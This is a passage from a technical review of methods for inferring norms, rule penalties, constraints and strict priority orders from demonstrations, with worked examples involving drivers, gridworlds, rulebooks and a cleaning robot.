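The observer could add a norm against walking, with weight w₅. Kasenberg and Scheutz attach propositions to states rather than actions, so the state would also have to record whether the agent had just moved. Going straight would then show only that w₂ is below 2w₁ + 2w₅. This is correct, but it no longer puts an upper limit on how much the demonstrator might care about the bad cell, because any w₂ satisfies the inequality if w₅ is large enough.

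Suppose instead that the agent can stand still and the bad cell becomes harmless after two steps. Waiting adds 2w₁ but no walking, so this demonstrator would wait, which would show that w₂ is above 2w₁. Going straight in the original grid seemed to show that w₂ was below 2w₁. No weights on the two norms fit both choices, so the observer would learn that something is missing from the list, but not what.

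### What work on suboptimal demonstrators offers

An observer who knows only the two norms would think the demonstrator who dislikes walking is making mistakes. Several recent methods for learning rewards allow for suboptimal demonstrators. None has been applied to norm weights, but we can work out what most of them would do in this example.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the observer to set an upper bound in advance on how far from optimal each demonstrator might be. The method keeps every reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is within that bound. With several demonstrators, it keeps only the rewards that meet every demonstrator's bound.

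The weights that the method would keep depend almost entirely on the bound, which the observer has to guess. For norm weights that sum to one, going straight has a cost of 1 and going round has a cost of 3w₁, so the method would keep all weights for which 1 − 3w₁ is at most the bound. With a bound of 0.15, it would keep ratios up to 2.53, which include the true value of 2.5. With a bound of 0.05, it would keep ratios only up to 2.16 and exclude the true value, and with a bound of 0.5, it would keep ratios up to 5.

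Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may not be available in practice. Their guarantees assume that the bounds are large enough to include the true reward, and they suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance.

Their method works best when different demonstrators make different mistakes. In one experiment, they used a grid of 400 cells with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far from optimal the true best policy was under the learned reward. With one demonstrator, this gap was 0.389 for their method and 0.564 for a maximum-entropy method, which uses a Boltzmann-style model of behaviour. With 20 demonstrators, it fell to 0.043 for their method but only to 0.550 for the other. Most people share a dislike of walking, however, so twenty people who all go straight because of it would give the observer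 the same inequality twenty times.

Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to demonstrators who don't fit their model, with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is. This limits the error a small unlisted motive can cause, but the observer can't use it to tell whether there is one.

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider information that the demonstrator had but the dataset leaves out. In their example, doctors give one treatment to patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. A standard method would classify a quarter of the decisions as mistakes. Benac and colleagues instead calculate the smallest adjustment to each episode that would make the decisions optimal, which gives a rough measure of how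 much information may be missing.

This would detect a demonstrator who goes straight when tired and round when rested, because they would make different choices in the same recorded situation. But it would miss a demonstrator who always dislikes walking, because weights with w₂ below 2w₁ fit that behaviour perfectly, so the smallest adjustment is zero.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address demonstrators who neglect something they care about. For example, someone carrying a cup past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. Merker and colleagues treat this variation as a sign that the demonstrations give little information about the neglected feature, in this case distance from the laptop. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. In their user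 study, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than without guidance.

The robot can ask only about features on its list, and a demonstrator who always spends exactly one step in the bad cell shows no variation. The robot would probably infer, correctly, that the person was paying attention to the bad cell, and wouldn't ask anything.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) is more direct but needs more from the demonstrator. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards the observer already knows, and using it to learn how rewards and behaviour are related. For the grid, an observer could first pay the demonstrator known amounts to take longer or shorter walks with no bad cells on the way. The payment at which the demonstrator agrees to the longer walk would show how much they dislike walking, and the observer could subtract this from the cost of each route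 before inferring the norms.

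## Learning rule penalties alongside a known task reward

The demonstrator who disliked walking misled the observer because the model explained every choice by norms. A separate line of research also gives the demonstrator a task. The observer knows the task's reward in advance, for example one point lost per minute of travel, and looks for rules that explain why the demonstrator didn't maximize that reward.

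Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for hard constraints, which are states, actions or features that the demonstrator never touches. They start from the maximum-entropy model of behaviour, which makes the demonstrator as random as the average of their behaviour allows. In a world without chance, this gives a Boltzmann rule for whole trajectories instead of single actions:

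P(τ) = exp(β·R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ breaks no constraint in C, and 0 otherwise,

where R(τ) is the total task reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β·R) over all trajectories that C allows. The observer already has the reward and the recordings, so a constraint can make the recordings more probable only by shrinking Z(C). The best constraint therefore rules out as much probability as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrator did.

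Suppose a driver can get to work in 10 minutes by the bus lane, 11 by the main road or 12 by a back street. At β = 1 and a reward of minus one per minute, the model gives the three routes probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The driver always takes the main road. A ban on the bus lane would raise the main road's probability from 24% to 73%, while a ban on the back street would raise it only to 27%, so the method infers a ban on the bus lane.

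Banning the back street as well would raise the probability to 100%, but the driver may have avoided it only to save a minute. Likelihood alone favours banning everything the demonstrator hasn't done. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore presents the objective with an extra term that penalises the number of constraints.

A hard constraint also has to hold in every recording. If the driver uses the bus lane on one trip in a hundred, perhaps on the way to hospital, a ban gives the recordings zero probability, so the method can't infer it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work. It makes the method unsuitable for inferring priorities, which show mainly when people break a norm.

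### From bans to penalties

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, replace the bans with penalties. Their method, MESC-IRL, assumes that the demonstrator receives the known task reward minus a penalty for each rule they break. Each step has a list of features φ, such as the cell the agent is in, its move and the colour of the cell, and each feature i has an unknown penalty cᵢ. The probability of a trajectory is approximately

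P(τ) ≈ (1/Z) · exp(R(τ) − c·φ(τ)) · Π P(s′ | s, a),

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the trajectory, and the product at the end is the probability that the world responds as it did. The scale of the reward takes the place of β.

The gradient of the log-likelihood, per recording, is the difference between two averages:

∇L(c) = (average of φ(τ) under the model) − (average of φ(τ) in the recordings).

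Learning raises a rule's penalty when the model predicts more violations than the demonstrator commits. Suppose that in 100 trips the driver takes the bus lane 10 times, the main road 66 times and the back street 24 times. Without a penalty, the model predicts the bus lane on 67% of trips. Learning raises the penalty to 2.88, where the model also predicts 10%.

The learned penalty is in minutes because the task reward is. Glazier and colleagues point out that the penalties are on the same scale as the known reward, so they don't have to sum to one as Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights do. A known reward also lets the observer estimate β. Neither the main road nor the back street breaks a rule, so how often the driver takes each one shows how strongly the driver responds to a one-minute difference in travel time.

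The learned penalties are accurate only if the known reward is correct. If the bus lane saved three minutes over the main road but the observer thought it saved one, the observer would still infer a penalty of 2.88 when the true penalty was 4.88. Motives missing from the reward distort the penalties just as they distort norm weights.

### When the world is uncertain

The product of transition probabilities doesn't fully account for chance, because the formula still treats random outcomes as if the demonstrator could choose them. Suppose a driver can take a sure route, with a reward of 0, or a risky one that gains 3 or loses 3 with equal probability. The formula gives the sure route a relative weight of 1, the risky route with a gain 0.5·e³ = 10.04, and the risky route with a loss 0.5·e⁻³ = 0.02. Under these weights, the driver would take the risky route 91% of the time and almost always gain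 3 on it, even though the gain and the loss are equally likely.

Glazier and colleagues therefore adapt a later version, maximum causal entropy, in which the demonstrator can only choose actions and has to accept what follows. It works backwards from the end:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′), V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where r is the task reward minus the penalties, the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Both routes now have a value of 0, so the driver takes each half the time, and the risky one goes badly half the time. The gradient keeps its form, with the model's average computed from this policy and the true transition probabilities.

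The change matters for norms because the agent doesn't choose to slip. When the agent in the nine-cell grid tries to go north and slips into the bad cell, the uncorrected formula treats the slip as evidence for a lower penalty on that cell. The causal version scores only the decision to go north.

### Tests on grids

Glazier and colleagues tested MESC-IRL on simulated grids of 81 cells with eight possible moves. A straight move reduced the reward by 4, a diagonal move reduced it by about 5.7, and reaching the goal added 10. In the uncertain version, 10% of actions failed and became random moves. Every rule had a penalty of 50.

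They began with a single grid taken from Scobee and Sastry, with hard constraints and no chance, and drew 10 sets of 100 demonstrations. To compare the two methods, they had to convert penalties into probabilities that a rule exists:

ζ = sigmoid((penalty − σ)/σ),

where σ pools the standard deviations of the rewards in the original and the learned worlds. When they counted a rule as real at ζ ≥ 0.6, MESC-IRL did better than Scobee and Sastry's method with few demonstrations and about as well with many. The conversion is rather arbitrary. A penalty of exactly zero gets a probability of 27%, and the same penalty gets a lower probability in a world where rewards vary more.

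For soft constraints, the 2021 paper's tests used random grids with six blue cells, six green cells and six other penalised cells, with the start and goal at least eight moves apart. False positives, meaning penalties inferred where there were none, were rare even with few demonstrations and fell sharply as demonstrations increased. An error counted only if the estimated probability exceeded the true one by more than a threshold, and 0.2 worked best. The paper also reports few missed rules. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, do not measure missed rules, arguing that demonstrations carry no information about a penalised cell that no sensible route goes near.

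This is a weak test of learning trade-offs. Breaking a rule carried a penalty of 50 and a straight move a penalty of 4, so the demonstrator would walk up to twelve extra steps to avoid one violation. A detour that short is nearly always available on a grid nine cells wide, which made the penalties act almost like bans. They were also all equal, so the test can't show whether the method would rank a serious rule above a minor one.

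The 2022 paper also tests transfer. The group learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then used them as the starting point for learning from 50 more on a new grid. Over 50 random grids, this gave higher rewards and behaviour closer to the demonstrations than learning from scratch. Penalties on colours and moves can carry over, but penalties on particular cells are not meaningful once the layout changes.

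None of these demonstrations came from people. "Human-like" in the 2021 title refers to multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which attention jumps at random between attributes while preferences build up. The group used this model to combine a policy that ignores the rules with one that follows the learned penalties, and compared it with a weighted average of the two policies on 100 random worlds. The psychological model took shorter paths and broke fewer rules. This shows that it is a better controller on these grids, but not that it describes people better. The group planned to run experiments with human decision makers later.

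The psychology of choice matters for the likelihood. People tend to choose a compromise more often than either of two extremes, and Glazier and colleagues prove that a weighted average of two policies can't always reproduce this. The exponential formula is also limited, because in a deterministic world it makes the ratio between two routes' probabilities independent of which other routes exist. If adding a third route makes the driver more likely to choose the middle one, the fitted penalties will change with the map.

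Scobee and Sastry learned a task reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then looked for a constraint in recordings of people walking around an obstacle. The same two steps would suit norms, with a driver's time preferences learned first on roads where no rules conflict. But nobody can walk through an obstacle, so their data don't show how people weigh one rule against another.

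### The same likelihood with violation costs

Norms written in temporal logic fit into this model without a task reward. The total cost of a trajectory is then its weighted violation cost:

P_w(τ) = exp(−β·w·Viol(τ)) / Z(w), Z(w) = Σ exp(−β·w·Viol(τ′)),

where the sum runs over every trajectory of the recorded length that the world allows from the same start. For n recordings τ₁, …, τₙ in a world without chance, the log-likelihood is

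L(w) = −β·Σ w·Viol(τₖ) − n·log Z(w).

This function is concave in the weights w, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The first term is linear in w because the weights don't affect the violation costs of a finished trajectory. In the second term, log Z is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is always convex, and the minus sign makes the term concave. Any local maximum is still global when the weights are required to be non-negative and sum to one.

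This also follows from the derivatives. The gradient is nβ times the difference between the model's average violation and the recorded average. The matrix of second derivatives is −nβ² times the covariance matrix of the violation costs under the model. A covariance matrix is never negative in any direction, but it can be zero in some. For exact opposites, such as the real norms and distractors in the GridWorld test, raising both weights equally doesn't change the likelihood.

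Kasenberg and Scheutz's state-by-state objective isn't concave, and the trajectory version is concave only if the observer sees whole trajectories. If the camera records only the driver's turn into the street with the parked van, the observer has to add up the probabilities of passing the van wide and passing it tight. The likelihood then has two peaks again, one where the lane rule's weight is 0 and one where it is 1.

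Random transitions can also make the log-likelihood non-concave. Under the causal version, each step in a recording adds to it the average of V over the possible next states minus V for the state that occurred. These terms cancel out on average over many recordings, but may not with only a few. Even a concave log-likelihood can have its maximum at the edge of the allowed weights, so a driver who always crosses the line still gets a weight of zero on the rule against crossing it.

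### Adding up all the trajectories

The sum Z(w) is the hard part to compute. In a grid with four moves, there are about a million sequences of 10 moves and a trillion of 20. The product with the automata makes the sum manageable, because it turns the violation cost of a trajectory into a sum of penalties for single steps. The exponential of a sum is a product, so one can work backwards:

Z_t(s, q) = Σ exp(−β·penalty(s′, q)) · Z_{t+1}(s′, q′), with Z_T = 1,

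where the sum runs over actions, s′ is the next state, q′ the next state of the automata, and the penalty is the total weight of the norms that have to skip s′. With nine cells, four moves and 20 steps, this takes 720 multiplications. "Always" norms need no extra states here, since the automaton stays in one state and adds a penalty whenever the current label breaks the rule.

When a norm has memory, the same trajectory can have several runs through the automaton with suspensions that tie for the least violation. For example, if a car passes a no-overtaking sign and then overtakes for one step, deleting either moment satisfies the rule, so two runs tie. Adding up runs would count the trajectory twice and overstate the violation's probability. Each state in the recursion must therefore include a table of the least violation needed to reach every automaton state, the same table that Kasenberg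 and Scheutz's robot updates as it goes. The recursion applies the penalty for the lowest entry at the end. Every trajectory then counts once, but the number of states grows.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) addresses a similar problem when inferring a single specification. It encodes the world, unrolled over time, as a binary decision diagram, a compact way of storing a yes-or-no function. This reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in the episode length. Like the earlier *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), whose demonstrator satisfies the specification with some average probability, the method distinguishes only between trajectories that satisfy the specification and those that don't, and has no weights to trade one rule against another.

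### Many slightly bad routes against one good one

The trajectory model can make a worse choice more probable than the best one if there are more ways to carry it out. Suppose a driver can wait behind a van in one way, at a cost of 0, or cross the line to pass it in ten ways that differ in timing or width, each with a weighted cost of 2. At β = 1, each crossing is 0.135 times as probable as waiting. Together the crossings are 1.35 times as probable, so the model predicts that the driver will cross 58% of the time. At β = 5, the ten crossings have a combined probability of 0.05%, so the model almost always predicts waiting.

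The number of ways to cross depends on how finely the modeller divides the road. With 100 variants instead of ten, the model predicts a crossing 93% of the time at β = 1. If a real driver crosses half the time, the inferred penalty for crossing the line is 2.3 with ten variants and 4.6 with 100, so the finer division alone doubles it. The state-by-state objective has this problem to a lesser degree, because it assumes that the demonstrator follows the single best plan after each action.

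There is something realistic about the effect, since people often do prefer an option that they can carry out in many acceptable ways. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, build this preference into a model with two Boltzmann levels. The demonstrator picks a strategy, such as which objects to move and in what order, and then an execution of it. One parameter, β_traj, sets how closely the executions keep to the cheapest one, and another, β_plan, sets how reliably the demonstrator picks a good strategy. Each strategy has a "free energy", which works as its cost:

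F = −(1/β_traj) · log(average of exp(−β_traj·C) over sampled executions),

where C is the cost of an execution and any execution that fails or breaks a constraint adds zero to the average. The probability of a strategy is proportional to exp(−β_plan·F).

Suppose a driver can wait, at a cost of 1, or try to squeeze past the van at no cost, but only one attempt in 20 fits through the gap. With β_traj = 1, waiting has a free energy of 1 and squeezing has −log(0.05) = 3. At β_plan = 2, the model gives waiting a probability of 98%. If it compared only the lowest-cost execution of each option, that probability would be 12%. Because F uses an average, not a sum, dividing the crossing into 100 variants instead of ten makes no difference if the added variants have similar costs and are equally likely to succeed.

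For norms, the two levels would separate a learner driver who wobbles over the line from one who decides to cross it to overtake. A model with a single β needs a low value to explain the wobbling, so it also treats the deliberate choices as weak evidence. With two parameters, β_traj can be low while β_plan is high.

Zandonati and colleagues use the model to teach robots from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes programs that specify goals, their order and constraints, and a planner scores how rational each program would make the demonstration. The benchmark consists of two-dimensional tasks that mainly test spatial reasoning, with people steering the demonstrator. After three demonstrations, robots succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time, against 22% when the vision-language model worked without the planner's scores. Removing the scores removes both levels of the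 model at once, so this difference doesn't show what separating them adds. People asked to describe the task after watching the same demonstrations did better than the method's top answer. This second comparison concerns how well people interpret others, so it doesn't test whether demonstrators behave as the two-level model predicts.

Rational Inverse Reasoning doesn't infer priorities either. Its constraints are hard, so it assigns zero probability to any program that the demonstration violates. It does favor specific constraints, much as Scobee and Sastry do. If few efficient ways of putting down a mug happen to keep it upright, an upright mug is strong evidence for a rule requiring that.

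### A demonstrator with a budget

All the penalty models assume that each violation incurs a penalty. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the demonstrator maximises the task reward while keeping the average violation within a limit. Its example is the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint would apply this rule to every trajectory, but the soft constraint allows some trajectories to use more as long as the average stays at 3 or below.

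In any one situation, a budget behaves like some penalty, but the size of that penalty depends on the situation. Suppose two drivers both want to save time. One has a fixed penalty, minding a crossing as much as 5 minutes of waiting, and the other has a budget of one crossing in ten trips.

| Wait behind the van | Driver with a penalty of 5 minutes | Driver with a budget of one crossing in ten trips |
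|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on every trip | Never crosses | Crosses on 10% of trips |
| 10 minutes on every trip | Always crosses | Crosses on 10% of trips |
| 2 minutes on half the trips, 10 on the rest | Crosses at every ten-minute wait | Crosses at a fifth of the ten-minute waits |

An observer who fits a penalty to the second driver, with β = 1 per minute, will estimate it at 4.2 minutes on the road with short waits and 12.2 minutes on the road with long ones. Data from either road alone would not reveal the mistake, so the observer has to vary the length of the wait to tell the two drivers apart. When the wait is short, the second driver also breaks the rule to save two minutes because there is room left in the budget. That doesn't seem to fit a norm that someone believes in, though it might describe a person who worries about getting caught too often.

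Gaurav and colleagues represent the constraint as a neural network and recover it by alternating between two steps. They find the best policy under the current constraint, then adjust the constraint so that the policies found so far break it more while the demonstrator's average stays within the limit. They prove that this converges to the demonstrator's behaviour if only one policy achieves the demonstrator's reward, but the guarantee does not cover the practical algorithm, which uses approximations.

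In two simulated grids, the method of Gaurav and colleagues learned constraints with mean squared errors of 0.08 and 0.04 relative to the true ones. The errors were 0.11 and 0.21 for the method in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on Scobee and Sastry's approach. Gaurav and colleagues also learned a constraint on speed and the gap to the car in front from recordings of traffic on German highways. Their constraint penalised fewer of the states that drivers had been in than the constraints learned by rival methods did. The drivers' true constraint is unknown, so this shows only that the learned constraint is compatible with how they drove.

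The method learns a single constraint and requires a known reward, so it can't rank several norms. Gaurav and colleagues explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints would produce the same trajectories. They also expect that, if the demonstrations are suboptimal, the method would learn a different constraint that makes the demonstrations look optimal.

### Learning the formulas with a budget of zero

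If the budget is zero, the demonstrator never breaks the rule, and the remaining problem is to identify the rule. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) searches for it among formulas of truncated LTL, a variant of LTL for recordings of finite length. A genetic algorithm looks for a short formula that every demonstration satisfies and that earlier policies often violate. A reinforcement learner then maximises the known task reward under that formula, using the product of the world with the formula's automaton, and its new behaviour goes back to the genetic algorithm. Because the policies are trained to maximise the task reward, any shortcut they take that the demonstrator avoided is evidence for a rule.

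In one simulated task, the agent had to stay away from red regions throughout and from blue ones until it reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the search found a formula with a different structure but almost the same meaning. Its minimum distances were 0.205 from red and 0.267 from blue, instead of 0.2 and 0.25. Trajectories that satisfied it broke the true rule 1.3% of the time. The rate was 18.5% when the true rule was to visit red, green and blue in that order.

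Cho and colleagues then trained new policies under the learned formulas in unfamiliar environments. With one exception, policies from the rival methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of episodes. ILCL had the lowest violation rates, but its policies still broke the rule in 63.3% of episodes when inserting a peg into a tilted hole. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the measure, which counts an episode as a failure after a single momentary violation, and partly to the reinforcement learner, which relaxes the constraint to earn more reward.

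The search gives a formula a score of zero if any demonstration violates it, so a driver who crosses the line once to pass a broken-down vehicle would eliminate "never cross the line" from the candidates. An observer could avoid this by learning the formulas from trips without conflicts, then using the concave likelihood to fit the weights to trips where the driver had to break a norm. But the observer would need to know which trips contained a conflict before knowing the norms.

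## Demonstrators with strict rule priorities

Weights, penalties and budgets all let a large enough gain on a minor norm make up for a loss on a major one. Some people may not accept such trade-offs. A driver might refuse any extra danger to a pedestrian, however much time it saved, and consider time only when two routes are equally safe. Tůmová and colleagues gave their 2013 planner strict priorities of this kind. To infer such priorities from behaviour, an observer needs to know which choices a strict order predicts and whether weights could produce the same choices.

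### Rulebooks

In a set of rules, some can have a strict order of priority while others are left unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a format for rule sets like this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and used it to specify the behaviour of self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rule can be any function that gives each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. A speed-limit rule could score the time the car spends above 45 km/h, or that time multiplied by the largest excess over the limit. A collision rule could score the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it can't avoid a collision.

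A rulebook is a set of rules with a pre-order on them. One rule may rank above another, or two rules may be ranked equally or not ranked against each other at all. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. When every rule ranks above or below every other, this reduces to the strict order of the 2013 planners.

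In one example, a car approaches an obstacle and has four options. It can stop (a), squeeze past within its lane (b), cross the lane boundary and keep its distance (c), or do the same on a longer path (d). The rule against getting blocked ranks highest and the rule for short paths lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, unranked relative to each other. Stopping is then the worst option, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, since both avoid getting blocked, b is worse on clearance, and c is worse on lane keeping. The best option is b if the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, and c if the ranking is reversed.

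Censi and colleagues count this openness as an advantage because it lets a national rulebook leave details to local ones. They prove that a designer can rank two unranked rules, add a new rule at the bottom, or merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum without overturning any strict preference the rulebook already implied. A rulebook can therefore combine weights and strict order in the way Kasenberg and Scheutz sketched.

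The unranked rulebook allows the driver to take either b or c but gives neither a probability, so an observer can't calculate a likelihood without a further assumption. One option is to assume that the driver chooses by a fair coin flip each time. If the driver squeezes past five times in a row, this record has a probability of 1 under the order with lane keeping on top and 1/32 under the unranked rulebook. If the driver squeezes past four times and crosses once, neither strict order fits all five choices. The unranked rulebook fits them, but so would weights that make the two options about equally bad.

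Splitting a rule can also change how an observer should explain a choice. Censi and colleagues consider a car that must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks a rule against collisions that are the car's own fault above a rule against collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. An observer with a single collision rule and a lane rule could explain this by the lane rule alone, and would miss that the car was avoiding a collision that would be its own fault.

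### Turning a strict order into one number

Strict priority orders are awkward to optimise when violation costs are continuous. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, from April 2026, gives the example of two trajectories with costs (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). A strict order prefers the first because its cost on the higher-priority rule is 0.001 lower, even though its cost on the lower-priority rule is 98 higher.

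In general, such an order also cannot be expressed as a single number to minimise. Each possible cost on the higher rule would need its own interval of the number line, to hold the outcomes with that cost and different costs on the lower rule. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But a continuous cost has more possible values than there are fractions.

The planner avoids both problems by rounding. It divides each rule's range of costs into intervals, numbers them from zero, and replaces each cost with the number of its interval. Because each rule then has only finitely many possible costs, a rule can have a weight large enough to outweigh all lower-priority rules combined. In the running example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. The collision rule has one interval of violation, the rule for making progress has six, and the lane rule has three.

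| Trajectory | Collision (weight 32) | Progress (weight 4) | Lane (weight 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but ends up partly out of its lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The progress rule has a weight of 4 because the lane rule's cost never exceeds 3. The two lower rules have a maximum combined cost of 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, so any collision weight above 27 would work. The planner uses powers of two, which let a computer pack the costs into one integer by shifting bits. An ordinary solver can then minimise this integer. A demonstrator who planned this way would have both strict priorities and a set of weights, so the weight-fitting methods could in principle describe that demonstrator.

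Rounding can reverse a preference. In the table, the car that gets furthest makes slightly more progress than the one that ends up partly out of its lane. An unrounded strict order would therefore prefer the car that gets furthest, but the rounded order puts both in the same progress interval and then ranks them by the lane rule. An observer who assumed no rounding would see a driver give up progress to stay nearer the lane and wrongly conclude that the lane rule ranks higher. In 10,000 random test problems, the average error from rounding fell as the number of intervals rose, which helps a designer who wants to approximate the unrounded order. An observer has to find out how coarse the demonstrator's rounding is, because people may treat even fairly large differences as negligible.

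The researchers ran the planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 rules. Respecting the car's physical limits and avoiding collisions ranked highest, and keeping to a schedule ranked lowest. The top two rules had one interval each and the other ten had 31 each, so a single integer covering all 12 rules takes 52 bits. The top rule's weight is 2⁵¹ (about two quadrillion) times the bottom rule's.

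The planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another while holding the earlier results fixed, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In one simulation, the car moved out of its lane to let an ambulance pass. An observer could infer that the ambulance rule ranks above the lane rule, but this gives the order of only one of the 66 pairs among 12 rules.

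### Measuring violation in space and time

The 2026 planner measures violations by both size and duration. Ordinary STL robustness ignores duration, so it gives the same score to a car that swings out of its lane and returns as to one that swings out equally far and stays there. A measure of duration alone would score a wheel on the line the same as a car in the ditch if both lasted equally long. For every later step of a violation after it begins, the planner adds the size of the violation at that step to w·τ/K, and it takes the largest sum. Here τ is the number of steps since the violation began, K is the number of steps in the planning horizon, and w is a weight that the designer picks.

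In the 12-rule test, w and K were both 15, so each further step of 0.2 seconds added as much cost as one metre of deviation. A car that is half a metre over the boundary for ten steps has a cost of 9 + 0.5 = 9.5. A car that is two metres over for three steps has a cost of 2 + 2 = 4, so the planner chooses the deeper, shorter excursion. With w at 1.5, the costs would be 1.4 and 2.2, and the planner would choose the longer, shallower one. Even with a strict order between rules, the planner still trades duration against depth within each rule. A driver's choice between a long, shallow crossing and a short, deep one is therefore evidence about w but not about rank.

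The measure uses only the worst stretch of violation, so a second excursion of the same size doesn't change its value. The deletion cost of the 2013 planner would count both. The researchers had good evidence that the combination helps to tell manoeuvres apart, which was their purpose. When they compared 21 hand-made trajectories for a car that had pulled out to overtake, plain robustness gave the same value to all 11 that would turn back towards the lane. In the ambulance scenario, the car left the road and never came back when the measure was based only on time.

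### When weights reproduce a strict order

The rounded planner is an instance of a general condition. Let δᵢ be the smallest difference in violation cost that two behaviours can have on norm i, if they differ at all, and let Mⱼ be the largest difference possible on norm j. Weights are certain to reproduce a strict order if, for every norm i,

wᵢ·δᵢ > Σ wⱼ·Mⱼ, where j runs over the norms that rank below i.

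The smallest possible violation of a norm must outweigh the largest possible gain on everything ranked below it. The fixed rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from 2013 meet this condition. No weights can meet it if a cost has no upper limit, because Mⱼ is then infinite, or if costs are continuous, because δᵢ is then zero.

The cleaning robot can serve as a test case. Its weights run from 1 for dirty rooms to 40,000 for injury, and discounting caps each norm's violation cost at 100, so M is 100 for every norm. First let δ be 1, the violation cost of one immediate violation.

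| Norm | Weight | Most that all lower norms can add | Does one immediate step outweigh them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interrupt | 5 | 100 | No |
| Avoid damage | 200 | 600 | No |
| Prevent injury | 40,000 | 20,600 | Yes |

The robot would interrupt someone to avoid six steps of dirt. One step of damage outweighs any amount of dirt, which can add at most 100, but 51 steps of interruptions outweigh one step of damage, and endless interruptions would add 500. Only the injury norm takes strict precedence over everything below it, and only when the injury is close. An injury t steps away counts 40,000 × 0.99ᵗ, which at t = 67 falls below 20,600, the most the lower norms can add together. At t = 528 it falls below 200, the weight of one step of damage, so the robot would accept an injury that is certain to happen that far ahead to avoid one step of damage now.

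Larger weights would help with immediate violations. For example, weights of 1, 101, 10,201 and 1,030,301 meet the condition when δ is 1. But the discounting that keeps the totals finite also makes distant violations arbitrarily small. The smallest step, δ, is therefore zero, and no finite weights give a strict order over an unlimited future.

Chance has the same effect. If the robot minimises expected cost, an injury with a probability below 0.5% counts for less than one step of certain damage. The problem takes another form in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023). Its language lets a user write "A, or failing that B" and rank one such preference above another. The planner numbers the possible combinations in strict order, divides each number by the number of combinations plus one, and minimises the expected result.

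Suppose a robot should deliver medicine by noon, or failing that by evening, and should use the quiet corridor, or failing that the main one, with delivery time mattering more. From best to worst, the four combinations score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and failure scores 1. A plan that is certain to deliver by noon through the main corridor scores 0.4. A plan that uses the quiet corridor but has a 30% chance of arriving only in the evening has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. The planner minimises the expected score, so it picks the second plan and risks an evening delivery in order to use the quiet corridor. The scores rank outcomes strictly by priority, but minimising the expected score does not rank uncertain plans that way.

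A strict priority order would be hard to live by if it applied to risks. A driver who ranked avoiding collisions first would take any detour that lowered the chance of a crash by one in a billion, and would probably not drive at all. If people have strict priorities, they must also treat some differences in risk as too small to matter.

### One β for every level

Widely spaced weights also cause a difficulty with the rule for errors. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's inverse method, the weights sum to one and a single β governs every choice. Their GridWorld test used β = 150. The cleaning robot's weights add up to 40,206. Dividing each weight by that sum and applying the Boltzmann policy gives the probability that the modelled demonstrator avoids one step of each violation when nothing else affects the choice.

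| Violation | Weight | Normalised weight | Probability of avoiding one step at β = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty room | 1 | 0.000025 | 50.1% |
| Interruption | 5 | 0.00012 | 50.5% |
| Damage | 200 | 0.0050 | 67.8% |
| Injury | 40,000 | 0.995 | Practically 100% |

An observer who started from the true weights would put the odds against the robot leaving a room dirty for one more step at e^0.0037, which is almost even. The robot that set these weights vacuums whenever it can, so the observer could barely explain its behaviour.

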